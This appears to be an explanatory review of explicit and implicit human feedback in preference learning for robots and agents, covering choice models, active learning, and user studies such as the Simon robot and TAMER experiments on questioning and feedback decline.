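# Implicit and Explicit Feedback in Learning Human Preferences: Why Repeated Questions Annoy People and What Passive Signals Can Replace

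## What are explicit and implicit feedback?

Explicit and implicit feedback are two kinds of evidence from which a machine can learn what a person wants. A person gives explicit feedback on purpose, to tell the machine what they prefer. Implicit feedback is evidence drawn from behaviour or reactions that the person never meant as teaching.

A kitchen robot is handing ingredients to someone making pizza. Most cooks put the sauce on first, but a few insist on starting with the cheese, and the robot doesn't yet know which this cook prefers. It can ask, or it can watch which ingredient the cook reaches for. Asking gets a clear answer but interrupts the cook. Watching avoids the interruption but is harder to interpret, because the cook may have taken the cheese only because it was nearer. Candon, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Human Preferences over a Human-Robot Collaboration*, put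 people in a similar kitchen with a robot arm and two buttons for judging the robot.

### The basic terms

A preference is a person's ranking of outcomes. For example, a cook making pizza might prefer the cheese under the sauce rather than on top of it. To calculate with preferences, a machine usually uses a reward model, a function that gives each possible course of action a number, higher for what the person likes better. For pizza, the model can be a short list of weights, such as one for "cheese before sauce" and another for "only one ingredient on the counter at a time". The model is always an estimate. Metz, Lindner and colleagues (2024), in *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning*, note that where people judge by taste, and perhaps inconsistently, there may be no true reward function to recover.

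A preference query is a question from the system that asks a person to state, rate or compare what they want. For example, *Learning Personalized Agents from Human Feedback* (2026) describes a language-model agent that asks for clarification before it acts and keeps a separate memory for each user. People can also give explicit feedback without being asked, such as by pressing the thumbs-down under a chatbot's answer. Metz and colleagues argue that designers should interpret volunteered feedback differently from answers to a direct question, because people who volunteer it are probably very pleased or very displeased.

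Implicit feedback is familiar from film and shopping sites. Schnabel, Bennett and Joachims (2018), in *Improving Recommender Systems Beyond the Algorithm*, count star ratings as explicit feedback, and clicks, navigation and time spent on an item as implicit. They prefer to train on implicit feedback because it is plentiful and collecting it doesn't bother anyone. Passive sensing means collecting implicit feedback with cameras, eye trackers, wearables or brain sensors while the person does something else. It includes tracking a reader's eyes across a web page, but not counting clicks.

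Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026) observe in *Toward Personalized LLM-Powered Agents* that explicit signals are informative but rare. Developers therefore often rely on implicit signals, which require someone to interpret the user's behaviour. In AIhub's *Interview with Kate Candon* (2025), Candon, a roboticist, recalls that using implicit feedback alone was "just so hard" that she turned to combining it with explicit feedback.

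### Intention as the dividing line

Researchers disagree about where explicit feedback ends and implicit feedback begins, mostly because some sort signals by channel and others by purpose. Poole and Lee (2021), in *Towards Interactive Reinforcement Learning with Intrinsic Feedback*, sort by channel. They class buttons and very simple language as explicit, class faces, posture and tone of voice as implicit, and put brain and body signals in a third category, "intrinsic". Sorting by channel can group deliberate signals with implicit ones. For example, Alonso (2019), in *Learning User Preferences via Reinforcement Learning with Spatial Interface Valuing*, classes a thumbs-up held out to a motion sensor as body language, alongside the "subtle cues" of implicit feedback. Researchers also classify language differently. Metz and colleagues class it as implicit because software must interpret the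 words before it can use them, while *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) classes it as explicit.

The survey itself distinguishes the two by purpose. People communicate explicitly to give feedback, and implicitly as a side effect of doing something else. This is the better distinction, because purpose changes what people do. Someone cooking a chicken for dinner just washes their hands and carries on, while someone teaching a novice makes sure the novice sees the washing. The example comes from *Showing versus Doing* (Ho, Littman and colleagues, 2016), which tested the idea on simple grid games. In the first game, half of the participants were told to reach a goal and the other half to show a partner where the goal was. Those who were showing took routes that ruled out the other goals 1.8 times out of three on average, against 1.05 for those who were just playing.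 In a second game, coloured tiles were either safe or carried a penalty, and the demonstrators made detours to safe tiles and walked in loops over them. These extra steps didn't help them reach the goal, but an onlooker could learn from them which colours were safe.

A learner that mistakes ordinary behaviour for teaching, or teaching for ordinary behaviour, draws the wrong conclusion. In an example from *Literal or Pedagogic Human?* (Milli and Dragan, 2019), a robot trying to learn whether it may walk on the grass sees a person take the pavement. If the robot began with even odds, and the person was simply going somewhere and would have picked grass or pavement at random had both been allowed, the chance that grass is allowed falls from a half to a third. If the person was teaching, they would have walked on the grass to show that it was allowed, so taking the pavement means that grass is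 forbidden. A robot that wrongly assumes the person was teaching therefore becomes certain that grass is forbidden, when it should put the chance at two thirds.

Milli and Dragan prove that in any game where person and robot share the same payoff, a robot that wrongly assumes the person is teaching does no better, and usually worse, than one that wrongly assumes the person isn't. The proof requires the robot to respond perfectly to the kind of person it assumes. But the same ranking held on data from the coloured-tile game, where the robot that assumed no teaching did at least as well as the other robot even with people who were trying to teach. It therefore seems safer for a system to assume that someone isn't teaching when it can't tell.

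Intention settles some awkward cases and leaves others a little awkward:

- **Editing a draft.** An assistant drafts an email and its user rewrites the second paragraph before sending it. The user wants a better email, so the edit is implicit feedback. Had they made the same edit so that the assistant would pick up their style, it would be explicit, and nothing in the text would show the difference. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* accordingly leaves both intent and explicitness open for this class of feedback, which it calls improvements.
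- **Correcting a robot's arm.** Someone who shoves the arm away from a glass is trying to save the glass. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, describe such shoves, and the panicked press of an off switch, as information that people "leak". Xu and colleagues list corrections among explicit signals, which fits a typed "no, in kilometres" better than it fits a shove.
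- **Rephrasing a request.** This is two signals in one. The new wording is a deliberate instruction, so it is explicit. That the person had to ask again is implicit evidence that the first answer missed.
- **A polite thumbs-up.** Here the test strains, since the person intends courtesy more than instruction. Still, they pressed a button knowing that it reports approval. It is explicit feedback that happens to be false.

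### The standard model of choice

To learn from any of this, a system needs a rule that connects what people do to what they want. The standard rule holds that people usually pick the option they value more, but not always, and that they slip more often when the options are close. In symbols, the probability of choosing an option is proportional to exp(β × its value), where exp is the exponential function and β, the rationality parameter, is a number for how reliably the person picks what they value more. To turn the proportions into probabilities, divide each by the sum over all the options:

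P(choose A) = exp(β × value of A) / [exp(β × value of A) + exp(β × value of B)]

Economists and psychologists use the same rule, often under the name Boltzmann rationality. For two options, the formula reduces to 1 / (1 + exp(−β × difference in value)), so only the difference matters.

Suppose the cook values cheese-first one unit more than sauce-first. At β = 0.1 the cook picks cheese with probability 0.525, barely better than a coin toss. At β = 1 the figure is 0.73. At β = 10 it is 0.99995, and the cook practically never slips. (Doubling every value has the same effect as doubling β, so a β means nothing without the scale of the values it goes with.)

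The robot can also use the rule in reverse, to infer the cook's preference from the cook's actions. It starts by assigning equal probability to the cook preferring cheese first by one unit and sauce first by one unit. The cook then reaches for the cheese. At β = 1, a cook who prefers cheese first does this with probability 0.73, and one who prefers sauce first does it with probability 0.27. By Bayes' rule, the robot's probability that the cook prefers cheese first rises from 0.5 to 0.73. It rises to 0.88 after a second reach for the cheese and 0.95 after a third.

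If the robot had started by assuming, reasonably, that nine cooks in ten put sauce first, the first reach would raise the estimate only from 0.10 to 0.23, and it would take three reaches to pass one half. β matters just as much. At β = 0.1, starting from even odds, the robot would need cheese to lead sauce by thirty choices to be 95% sure, which would take around 600 pizzas with a cook that erratic.

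The arithmetic is the same whether the cook was answering a question or just making a pizza. Jeon and colleagues built their paper on that observation. They use one formula for comparisons, demonstrations, shoves and off switches, which works as long as the designer can say what the person was choosing between and what each option would have meant for the robot's behaviour. Pressing the off switch, for example, is a choice between "stop here" and "carry on as planned". A system can also combine different kinds of evidence by multiplying their probabilities, with a separate β for each kind. If cooks answer questions at β = 3 and reach for jars at β = 1, one answer counts as much as three reaches.

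The system knows the options better when it asks a question, because the question presents them to the person. With observed behaviour, the designer has to guess what the options were, and the guess can be wrong. If the sauce jar was empty, both kinds of cook would have taken the cheese, so the reach is no evidence of what the cook prefers. A robot that assumes the jar was full will still move its estimate to 0.73.

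### Active learning and the tireless oracle

In active learning, a system chooses which questions to ask, usually those whose answers it expects to be most informative. One common method is to train several reward models on the same data and ask about the cases where their predictions differ. Another is to keep a probability for each possible reward, as the robot above does, and pick the question expected to change those probabilities most. Bıyık, a roboticist at the University of Southern California, combines this kind of selection with comparisons, rankings and ratings so that a robot learns more from each one.

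The information gained from an answer can be measured in bits. A fully reliable answer gives one bit when "yes" and "no" were equally likely. At β = 1, asking the cook about sauce and cheese yields 0.16 bits when the robot assigns equal probability to both preferences, but 0.03 bits once it assigns 95% to one of them, so by then it should ask about something else. Cruder versions of the method choose whichever question has the least predictable answer. If the cook hardly cares when the olives go on, the answers will be close to random, and the robot will keep asking about olives forever. Better criteria select questions whose answers could reduce the robot's uncertainty about the cook's preferences.

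The literature calls the person who answers questions an oracle, which in the strongest sense means someone who answers every question correctly and never tires. Few researchers would say this describes a real person, but they can end up assuming it when they test their methods. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* notes that many studies evaluate new algorithms on simulated answers. In the work of Candon and colleagues, the simulated cook judged the robot at every step, and always correctly, although the human participants could choose whether to press the feedback buttons.

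A finite β fixes half of the assumption because it allows for mistakes, but setting it too high is still harmful. If the system assumes β = 10 for someone who really answers at β = 1, it will rate a question as six times as informative as it is. Worse, it will treat the matter as settled after one answer, and it will be wrong 27% of the time.

The model still assumes that the person never tires, since β is normally the same for the first question as for the two-hundredth. Lindner and El-Assady (2022) object in *Humans are not Boltzmann Distributions* that people's energy and motivation change during an interaction, and that most models don't account for this. The two-option formula also can't represent a person who ignores the question. A designer can add silence as a third option, but then has to decide what it means. Metz and colleagues mention that a system can treat silence as agreement,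 which is reasonable for a contented user but wrong for one who has stopped reading the questions.

### Annoyance and disengagement

Repeated questions can annoy people and make them disengage. Candon and colleagues warn that expecting constant explicit feedback can lead to "frustration and disengagement". Annoyance is irritation that people report in a rating or a comment, and researchers measure it by asking people how they feel, which adds another question. Disengagement is a fall in answers, attention or use, which researchers measure by counting.

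Annoyance and disengagement can occur separately. A paid labeller may hate the four-hundredth comparison but still complete it because the job requires it. A user who likes an assistant may stop using its feedback buttons because they are busy, or because the assistant already gets most things right. Falling response rates are therefore not evidence of irritation, nor are irritated comments evidence that people stopped answering. Annoyance and disengagement also harm a learner differently. An annoyed person who keeps answering may answer carelessly, which amounts to a lower β, and the system goes on collecting data that are worse than they look. A disengaged person leaves gaps, and the remaining answers are likely to come from the people, or the moments, with the strongest feelings.

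## What did studies find when machines kept asking questions?

*Designing Interactions for Robot Active Learners* (Cakmak, Chao and Thomaz, 2010) describes one experiment in which people who taught a robot called Simon complained when it asked a question after every example. Later writers have tended to remember these complaints, but the teachers also rated those sessions as more enjoyable than sessions in which Simon asked nothing, and they answered a larger share of its questions when it asked constantly than when it asked now and then.

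### The nine-person pilot

*Transparent Active Learning for Robots*, by Chao, Cakmak and Thomaz, reports an experiment with Simon, a humanoid robot whose ears light up in different colours. In a pilot for the experiment, nine people taught Simon what words like "house" and "snowman" meant by arranging paper shapes on a table. For seven of them, Simon used active learning to choose which example to request next. It couldn't speak yet, so it asked by pointing at one shape, looking towards a group of others, and lighting its ears in the colour of the shape it was requesting. These gestures could be misread (red ears, for instance, could look like anger), and five of the seven people didn't realise they were questions.

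Only two people knew they were answering questions, and one of them realized it only at the third of four words. Both wanted a more active part in the teaching. One said he felt like he wanted to "disobey" the robot and sometimes "gave in" out of "pity". He also thought its questions were inefficient, because each changed only one shape. The other was glad the robot could work out for itself what it needed, but he still added extra examples to be safe, and 12% of his examples taught it nothing new. The two people whose robot never asked questions wished that it would, or that they could ask it what it didn't understand.

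The pilot is weak evidence about constant questioning, and it concerns control and trust. Chao and colleagues don't mention annoyance. They used the pilot to form hypotheses, and predicted that people would be dissatisfied both with a robot that controlled the whole lesson and with one that left all the control to them.

### How people taught Simon

For the main experiment Simon got a voice, and 24 people each taught it four concepts. The table held 24 paper pieces, in four colours, three shapes and two sizes. A concept was a rule about one piece placed above another. A house, for example, was any pink triangle above any square. The teacher put two pieces together and either told Simon whether they made a house or tested Simon by asking. Each session lasted until the teacher thought Simon had learned the concept or had stopped making progress.

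Six features could matter (the colour, shape and size of each piece), so after seeing one house Simon's software had 64 possible definitions left, one for each combination of features. Every further example eliminated the definitions that didn't fit it. The best question was about a pair that was a house under half of the remaining definitions, because either answer then halved the list. Six such answers cut 64 definitions to one, for a total of seven examples counting the first.

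A perfect teacher can teach the concept of a house with only five examples: two houses that differ in every feature that doesn't matter, and three near misses that each break one part of the rule. Cakmak points out in her thesis, *Guided Teaching Interactions with Robots* (2012), that a robot that chooses every example itself loses this advantage. But the advantage exists only if people teach that well, and mostly they didn't. Those who taught a concept exactly without any questions from the robot took 10.7 examples on average.

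Simon asked for examples with requests such as "Can you replace the bottom piece with a large pink circle?" To keep things simple for the teacher, it could ask to swap only one piece at a time, so it sometimes had to request a pair it could already classify in order to reach one it couldn't.

Everyone taught Simon in four modes:

- With no questions, the teacher chose every example.
- With constant questions, Simon asked for a new pair after every example that the teacher labelled.
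- With robot-timed questions, Simon asked only when the teacher's examples had stopped being informative, or when few informative pairs were left. (The 2010 paper and the thesis give different thresholds for this.)
- With questions on request, Simon asked only after the teacher said "Simon, do you have any questions?"

Cakmak and colleagues wanted to see how often people would do what Simon asked, so the experimenter told participants that they didn't have to.

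| Average per session, unless stated | No questions | Constant | Robot-timed | On request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People who taught the concept exactly | 6 of 24 | 24 of 24 | 23 of 24 | 20 of 24 |
| Final accuracy (F1 score) | 77.8% | 100% | 98.6% | 97.5% |
| Minutes spent teaching | 6.8 | 5.5 | 5.7 | 6.3 |
| Questions Simon asked | 0 | 6.5 | 3.0 | 3.3 |
| Share of questions answered | n/a | 79% | 69% | 66% |
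| Enjoyment (7 = best) | 4.92 | 5.46 | 5.46 | 6.04 |
| Difficulty (7 = hardest) | 2.92 | 2.17 | 3.00 | 2.88 |
| Robot's apparent intelligence (7 = best) | 4.08 | 5.54 | 5.12 | 5.75 |
| Clarity about what Simon knew (7 = clearest) | 4.08 | 5.08 | 5.17 | 5.17 |
| Control (1 = teacher, 7 = robot) | 2.50 | 4.46 | 3.25 | 3.25 |

### Learning

Questions helped Simon learn. Every teacher got the concept across exactly when Simon asked questions constantly, but only a quarter did when it asked none. The three modes with questions didn't differ significantly. Even with so few shapes, people found it hard to keep track of what they had covered, and without questions they stopped too early. They guessed that Simon would recognise 88% of future objects correctly, but its F1 score, which penalises both wrong acceptances and wrong rejections, was 78%. With questions, they underestimated Simon by four to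 six points and kept teaching after it had finished learning, which is one reason the sessions with questions weren't significantly shorter.

The comparison with no questions has a serious flaw, though. Every participant taught without questions first, so they had already practiced for one session before Simon asked them anything. Some of the increase from 6 to 24 successful teachers may be due to practice, and the experiment can't show how much. The questions must have helped a good deal, since each useful one removed about half of the remaining definitions. It is harder to argue that they also raised the ratings, because people may simply have enjoyed the robot more once they knew what they were doing.

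The study also tested each mode with only one concept. Everyone taught "house" without questions, "snowman" with constant questions, "alien" with robot-timed questions and "ice cream" with questions on request. Cakmak and colleagues tried to make the concepts equally hard, but many people rated a session's difficulty by how intuitive they found its concept. Order is less of a concern when comparing the three questioning modes, because participants went through them in all six possible orders equally often.

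### Enjoyment and control

All three modes with questions scored higher for enjoyment than the mode without. The difference was statistically significant for questions on request but not for constant questions, which scored half a point higher than no questions. (Cakmak's thesis lists the significant result under robot-timed questions instead, but two columns appear to be swapped, since robot-timed questions had the same average as constant ones.) People also thought Simon was more intelligent when it asked questions, and one participant called the session without them "very dull".

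People rated constant questioning and robot-timed questioning equally enjoyable, even though Simon asked fewer than half as many questions in the robot-timed version. They rated questions on request half a point higher, although these were about as rare as robot-timed ones. This suggests that who decided when to ask mattered more than how often Simon asked, but the difference could also come from people liking ice cream more than aliens.

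People rated the robot as having significantly more control when it asked questions constantly than in any other mode. Still, the average rating was 4.46 on a scale where 4 meant equal control, so people saw even a robot that tried to choose every example as roughly an equal partner, perhaps because they could ignore it.

In the survey, participants also had to choose between two of the modes, robot-timed questions and questions on request. The survey labeled these options by the sessions' concepts, "ALIEN" and "ICE CREAM". A third of participants preferred robot-timed questions, which they found less effort and more balanced. The rest preferred to decide when Simon could ask. The survey did not have participants choose between constant questions and none, which would have tested most directly whether people would rather be left alone.

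In the survey's comment boxes, some people complained about constant questions. One wrote that Simon "constantly asked questions, it was annoying". Others wrote that it asked when they didn't want to be asked, made them feel unnecessary, or "turned my brain off". But some people liked constant questions for much the same reason, with one writing "I didn't have to think", and people rated this mode the easiest of the four. Robot-timed questions struck some people as random and drew the one-word comment "frustrating". Questions on request drew the fewest complaints, mostly that prompting Simon took effort.

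Cakmak and colleagues call the comments they print a representative selection, but they don't say how many people made each kind, and none of their survey scales measured annoyance. The experiment therefore shows that constant questions annoyed at least one of the 24 people, and that several others disliked something about them. It can't show what share of people were annoyed, or whether those people also enjoyed themselves.

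When its questioning was "constant," Simon asked about six and a half questions in five and a half minutes, or about one every fifty seconds, and the teacher could end the session at any time. Using an assistant that asked questions at this rate all day would be a different experience.

### Which questions people ignored

In a study by Cakmak and colleagues, teachers answered 79% of the robot Simon's questions when it asked constantly, 69% when it chose when to ask, and 66% when they had asked for the questions themselves. The last figure is the strangest, since people ignored a third of the questions they had just invited. The researchers had expected the opposite pattern, with people answering more readily when Simon asked less, because that would be less demanding and leave them more in charge.

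Most of the gap in answer rates between constant and robot-timed questions disappears once useful questions are counted separately from useless ones, which asked about pairs that Simon could already classify. About 7% of Simon's questions were useless in the constant mode, compared with 26% in the robot-timed mode. In the robot-timed mode, Simon waited until few informative pairs were left, and by then it often couldn't reach one by swapping a single piece. People were good at spotting useless questions and answered only 9% of them in the constant mode and 17% in the robot-timed mode. The rates for useful questions work out at 84% and 87%, a very small difference in the direction that Cakmak and colleagues had predicted.

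The measure also overstates how often people ignored Simon's questions, because it counted a question as answered only if the teacher labelled the requested pair on the next turn. Several teachers instead set up the pair and tested Simon on it to check whether the question was worth answering, and found that Simon already knew the answer.

A second explanation from Cakmak and colleagues is that teachers who had started with their own plan didn't want to drop it when a question finally came. This would fit the low rate for questions on request, but the experiment didn't test it. The researchers recommend that a robot avoid uninformative questions, settle early on who is leading, and stick to that.

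Cakmak and colleagues suggest that questions on request suit expert teachers. Robot-timed questions ought to suit beginners, who give more uninformative examples, but these were the ones people found confusing. The researchers think constant questions may be the better choice for ordinary people until someone improves the timing, so they don't conclude that robots should ask less.

The experiment found some annoyance but no sign that constant questions made people disengage. A five-minute session can't show whether people would still be answering after a month.

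### Too many questions about films

In *Simultaneous Learning and Covering with Adversarial Noise* (Guillory and Bilmes, 2011), the complaint was more clearly about the number of questions. The paper is mostly mathematics about how to learn what someone wants and satisfy them at the lowest total cost. To try out the theory, Guillory and Bilmes built a website that recommended films and programmes from a Netflix catalogue of about 11,000 titles. It first asked about genre, decade, running time and cast, with questions like "Do you want to watch something from the 90s?"

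They built three versions, which differed in how far they trusted the answers:

- Site 1 ruled out a title as soon as one answer counted against it.
- Site 2 ruled out a title only after two answers had counted against it, so a single mistake couldn't eliminate the right film.
- Site 3 also allowed for mistakes, but used knowledge about films to do it. For example, a "yes" to one genre counted less heavily against related genres. It also favoured titles that could stand in for several similar ones, which often led it to recommend a few films early and then ask more questions.

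A system that allows for wrong answers asks more questions. The software gave one question the same weight as ten recommendations, so Site 1 would stop asking once about 20 titles were left, because another question was no longer certain to rule out more than ten. If every question split the catalogue evenly, Site 1 would reach that point after about ten questions. Site 2 would need about thirteen, because it ruled out a title only after two answers counted against it. Real genres and decades don't split a catalogue evenly, so the actual numbers would have varied with the answers, and the paper doesn't report them.

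Guillory and Bilmes asked each user to try all three sites in random order, and received 59 survey responses. Users rated their agreement with four statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Average agreement that the site asked the right number of questions before recommending anything was 3.44 for Site 1, 2.83 for Site 2 and 2.90 for Site 3. The gap between Sites 1 and 2 is noticeable, at about half a standard deviation, but plenty of people still didn't mind.

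Sites 2 and 3 have nearly the same score, but for different reasons. Several users felt that Site 2 asked too many questions, and one said its questions were too similar to earlier ones. Nobody seems to have thought this of Site 3, where users usually complained that poor or unexpected recommendations came too early. Some didn't notice that they could click "More" to get further questions, and for them the "right number" may well have been higher. This kind of rating doesn't show whether there were too many questions or too few, so without the comments a designer might have cut questions on both sites and made Site 3 worse.

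Users didn't find the questions hard. All three sites scored between 4.00 and 4.14 for how easy their questions were to answer, and Site 2 was barely behind Site 1. Site 2 apparently bothered people because they had to answer questions they felt they had already answered. Simon's teachers had reacted similarly, ignoring questions to which it already had the answers. But those questions really were useless, whereas Site 2 repeated questions to guard against mistakes, so a repeated question could be informative even if it seemed redundant to the user.

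Users also rated Site 1 the most useful, at 3.86 against 3.52 and 3.05, although it made no allowance for mistakes. Guillory and Bilmes attribute this to the difficulty of designing objectives by hand, not to the theory behind them. They may be right, but a wrong answer does little harm to someone choosing a film, and a second round of questions may not be worth the trouble.

The study had no version without questions, so it can't show whether people would prefer a site that asked none. Its survey also didn't measure annoyance.

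### "Users are people, not oracles"

*Power to the People*, a 2014 article by Amershi, Cakmak and colleagues, cites both studies in urging machine-learning researchers to study their users. Under the heading "Users are people, not oracles", they write that participants found Simon's constant questions "imbalanced and annoying", and that the questions reduced people's understanding of how the robot learned. They add that Guillory and Bilmes reported similar findings. They conclude that people aren't necessarily willing to keep telling a computer whether it is right or wrong, contrary to a basic assumption of active learning.

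The conclusion is sound if it means that a system can't count on an answer to every question. Simon's teachers ignored about a fifth of its constant questions, and an oracle in the sense of the previous section would have ignored none. The details of the summary fare less well:

- "Imbalanced" has support from the control ratings, although the average for constant questions was close to equal control.
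- "Annoying" rests on a written comment, with no rating behind it.
- The claimed decline in understanding runs against the ratings. People said that they had a clearer idea of what Simon knew with constant questions (5.08) than with none (4.08), and about as clear an idea as with the two gentler modes (5.17). The difference from no questions fell short of significance, but it certainly isn't a decline. Their estimates of Simon's accuracy were closer to the truth as well. A few people did write that they had stopped thinking or lost track, and the summary turns their comments into a general effect.
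- The "similar findings" from the film sites are that several users thought one version of three asked too many questions. Guillory and Bilmes didn't measure control or how well users understood the system.

Amershi and colleagues mention that active learning made the robot learn faster, but they leave out that Simon's teachers enjoyed every questioning mode more than the mode without questions. Cakmak led the robot study and co-wrote the summary, so the omission isn't an outsider's misreading. Amershi and colleagues were arguing for studying users, and complaints supported that argument better than a survey in which people were mostly content. But someone who read only the summary could easily conclude that the safest design is never to ask.

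Both experiments also predate language-model assistants, so it is unclear whether people would tolerate more or fewer questions from a chatbot. Answering Simon meant finding a paper shape, putting it in place and saying a sentence, while answering a chatbot means typing a few words or tapping an option. But a chatbot's question may interrupt someone's work, whereas Simon's teachers had come to the laboratory to teach.

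### What later papers cite

Before 2014, the claim that questions annoy people was already being treated as an established finding. Cakmak writes in her thesis that the pilot showed constant questioning to be undesirable, and that it can annoy people and damage longer-term interactions. She says the film study confirmed this. But only two people in the pilot had understood that Simon was asking them anything, and neither study followed anyone over the long term. The film study does show that people can feel a system asks too much, but it doesn't confirm what the two people in the pilot had talked about, which was control.

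For their warning about "frustration and disengagement", quoted in the previous section, Candon and colleagues (2026) cite a 2008 article by Andrea Thomaz and Cynthia Breazeal, *Teachable robots*, rather than the robot study or the film study. In the article, people trained a simulated cook named Sophie to bake a cake. MacQuarrie (2012) summarizes five experiments from it. In the first, people could only reward or punish what Sophie did, and 17 of 18 succeeded in teaching her the recipe. Later experiments let people guide her next action, which cut the number of actions she needed by 39%, and let her undo mistakes.

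None of these experiments, as MacQuarrie describes them, varied how often Sophie asked for help. The closest she came to asking was in one experiment where she looked at objects for longer when she was uncertain, and people responded with more guidance when she needed it and less when she didn't. If anything, this suggests that people will help a learner who shows that it is uncertain. Amershi and colleagues also discuss the 2008 article, but in other parts of their review, as evidence that people give more praise than criticism and try to steer what a learner does next.

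The citation fits Candon and colleagues' point somewhat better than it fits the claim about questions. They warned against expecting steady explicit feedback from someone busy with a task, and Sophie's trainers did have to give feedback throughout. But the trainers had nothing else to do, so their experience is weak evidence about a cook who is busy making a pizza. Candon and colleagues cite *Power to the People* for a different idea, that people are more satisfied when robots adapt to their preferences.

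## Do people give less feedback as time goes on?

People who train software by pressing reward buttons usually press them often at first and much less later. The best evidence comes from experiments with TAMER, a method that lets people without programming skills teach an agent (a program that chooses actions). These experiments measured disengagement by counting button presses, while the robot and film studies in the previous section relied mostly on what people said about being asked.

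### How TAMER works

A trainer watches the agent play a game such as Tetris and presses one key to reward a move and another to punish it. Each press counts as +1 or −1, and repeated presses make the signal stronger. The agent learns to predict how the trainer would reward each possible move and makes the move with the highest predicted reward, without using the game's score.

For Tetris, the software describes each possible placement of a piece with 46 numbers, such as how many holes it would add to the stack. The predicted reward is a weighted sum of these numbers. When the trainer responds, the software adjusts each weight:

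new weight = old weight + learning rate × (actual reward − predicted reward) × feature

A simplified agent might consider only holes, starting with a weight of zero and a learning rate of 0.1. It predicts a reward of 0 for a move that adds two holes, makes the move, and the trainer punishes it with −1. The weight becomes 0 + 0.1 × (−1) × 2 = −0.2. The agent now predicts −0.4 for a move that adds two holes and 0 for a move that adds none, so it will choose the second.

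Most reinforcement learning adds up expected rewards far into the future, but TAMER usually uses only the reward for the next move. This works because trainers already think ahead. For example, someone who punishes a move that leaves a hole in Tetris does so because of the trouble the hole will cause later.

The method can be quick. *Facial Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Dibeklioğlu and colleagues, 2020) applied it to a version of Super Mario, and Li's own agent reached 120 points after 12 rounds of training. A standard algorithm that learns from the game's score takes about 500 rounds to reach that level. But Li's agent stops learning whenever the trainer stops giving feedback, so a drop in feedback slows its learning.

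### How feedback falls

The largest TAMER experiment took place at the NEMO science museum in Amsterdam, where 561 visitors trained Mario for up to 15 minutes each. *A Large-Scale Study of Agents Learning from Human Reward* (Li, Hung and Whiteson, 2015) reports that 352 of them were children. Li and colleagues later analysed usable data from 498 visitors and found that the number of moves that received feedback rose early in training and then fell sharply in all four versions of the experiment.

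The visitors started out giving feedback at a high rate, though. The later analysis drew on about 207,000 key presses, or roughly 400 per trainer and one every two seconds. That pace would be hard to keep up, and a trainer who slowed to a quarter of it would still give far more feedback than most systems get.

In an earlier experiment, Li, Whiteson and colleagues (2015) put a Tetris agent on the internet and encouraged people to train it as often as they wanted for seven days (*Using informative behavior to increase engagement while learning from human reward*). Of the 51 people whose data they analysed, 16 used the plain version of TAMER. These 16 gave less feedback over time, and all of them had stopped before the agent had placed 2,800 pieces. Some people who saw extra information on the screen continued past 6,000. Because people stopped at different times, the decline in a group's feedback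 reflects both people giving less feedback and people quitting.

Li and colleagues also cite *How humans teach agents* (Knox, Glass and colleagues, 2012) for the pattern of plentiful early feedback and sparse later feedback, but this study is weaker support. Students trained a Tetris agent over 720 or 800 pieces, and Knox and colleagues describe the response rate in their first experiment as "quite high". In the second experiment, the successful trainers in one group still responded to about four in five pieces, or more, between the 161st and the 800th.

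Knox and colleagues also excluded nine people from the second experiment because they barely responded, and six because they stopped too soon. Those exclusions make sense for comparing how well people teach, but they remove the clearest cases of disengagement.

### Why people stop

Trainers might give less feedback because they are tired, because something else needs their attention, or because the agent now plays well enough. Li and colleagues describe an algorithm by MacGlashan and colleagues that is based on the last explanation. It is designed for praise that fades to zero as the agent comes to choose a good action reliably. If the trainer is just tired, the agent could treat the drop in praise as a sign that it has finished learning.

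Knox and colleagues tested in two ways whether people give less feedback once they are satisfied with the agent's performance. In the first experiment, 27 people knew they were teaching the agent, and 30 believed they were only critiquing a recording. Some of the researchers expected the teachers to cut their feedback dramatically once the agent was doing reasonably well, while the critics would have less reason to do so because they thought their feedback couldn't affect what they were watching. But the two groups gave feedback about equally often, and the data favoured no difference over a difference by more than four to one.

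This is some evidence against satisfaction as the explanation, but the instructions may have hidden an effect. They told people to press a key if the agent had made a good or bad move, which left little room for not responding to good ones. In the second experiment, Knox and colleagues asked people to reward or punish the agent only if they felt it was necessary, and the rate of feedback was lower.

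The second experiment tested whether bad play brings feedback back. It had three groups:

- **Normal play.** The agent always made the move with the highest predicted reward.
- **Bad play in response to silence.** The agent chose worse moves when its trainer's feedback became less frequent. The software gave so much weight to the latest moves that if a trainer who had responded to every piece skipped one, the measured frequency fell from 1 to 0.2.
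- **Bad play on someone else's schedule.** The agent played badly whenever a different trainer, in the second group, had gone quiet. This separated the effect of bad play from the effect of bad play that answers the trainer's own silence.

Across all trainers, the groups didn't differ significantly in how often they gave feedback. Knox and colleagues then looked only at trainers whose agents had learned to play reasonably well, because deliberate bad play is hard to notice in an agent that plays badly anyway. Among these, the 10 people whose agents responded to silence gave more feedback than the 16 with normal agents, but the difference was only marginally significant (p < 0.1).

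This is weak evidence that people start giving feedback again when the agent plays badly. Later papers, including Li and colleagues' Tetris study, report the increase without mentioning that it was limited to this subgroup. Even a clear increase wouldn't prove that people had stopped giving feedback because they were satisfied, since an odd move also gets the attention of someone who has stopped watching closely. Such an increase would count against exhaustion as the cause, because exhausted people shouldn't respond at all.

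In the full sample, both groups with deliberate bad play also ended up with significantly worse agents. Knox and colleagues suggest that feedback on bad moves doesn't help an agent choose among good ones, or that the trainers became frustrated and taught less well. Of the 15 people they excluded for barely responding or stopping early, nine came from the third group, whose agents played badly for no reason the trainer could detect. The numbers are small, but they fit the idea that pointless mistakes make people stop giving feedback.

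The extra information in Li's Tetris study is more revealing. One group saw a bar chart of how many rows the agent had cleared in each game, and another saw a chart of how uncertain the agent was about each move. Li, Hung and colleagues, in *Using Informative Behavior to Increase Engagement in the TAMER Framework*, the first report of the study, compare both groups with the plain version:

| Compared with the plain version | Performance chart | Uncertainty chart |
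|---|---|---|
| Time spent training | 220% more | 128% more |
| Moves the agent made in training | 565% more | 274% more |
| Key presses | 165% more | 390% more |
| Rows cleared per game after training (plain version: 926.5) | 1,241.8 | 645.1 |

The task was the same in all three groups, so fatigue alone can't explain why people with the plain version left so soon. Satisfaction doesn't explain it well either, because people with the performance chart could see their agents improving and still stayed longest. However, the figures imply that they pressed the keys less than half as often per move as people with the plain version, perhaps because the agent mostly needed watching. People who saw that the agent was uncertain pressed about 30% more often per move.

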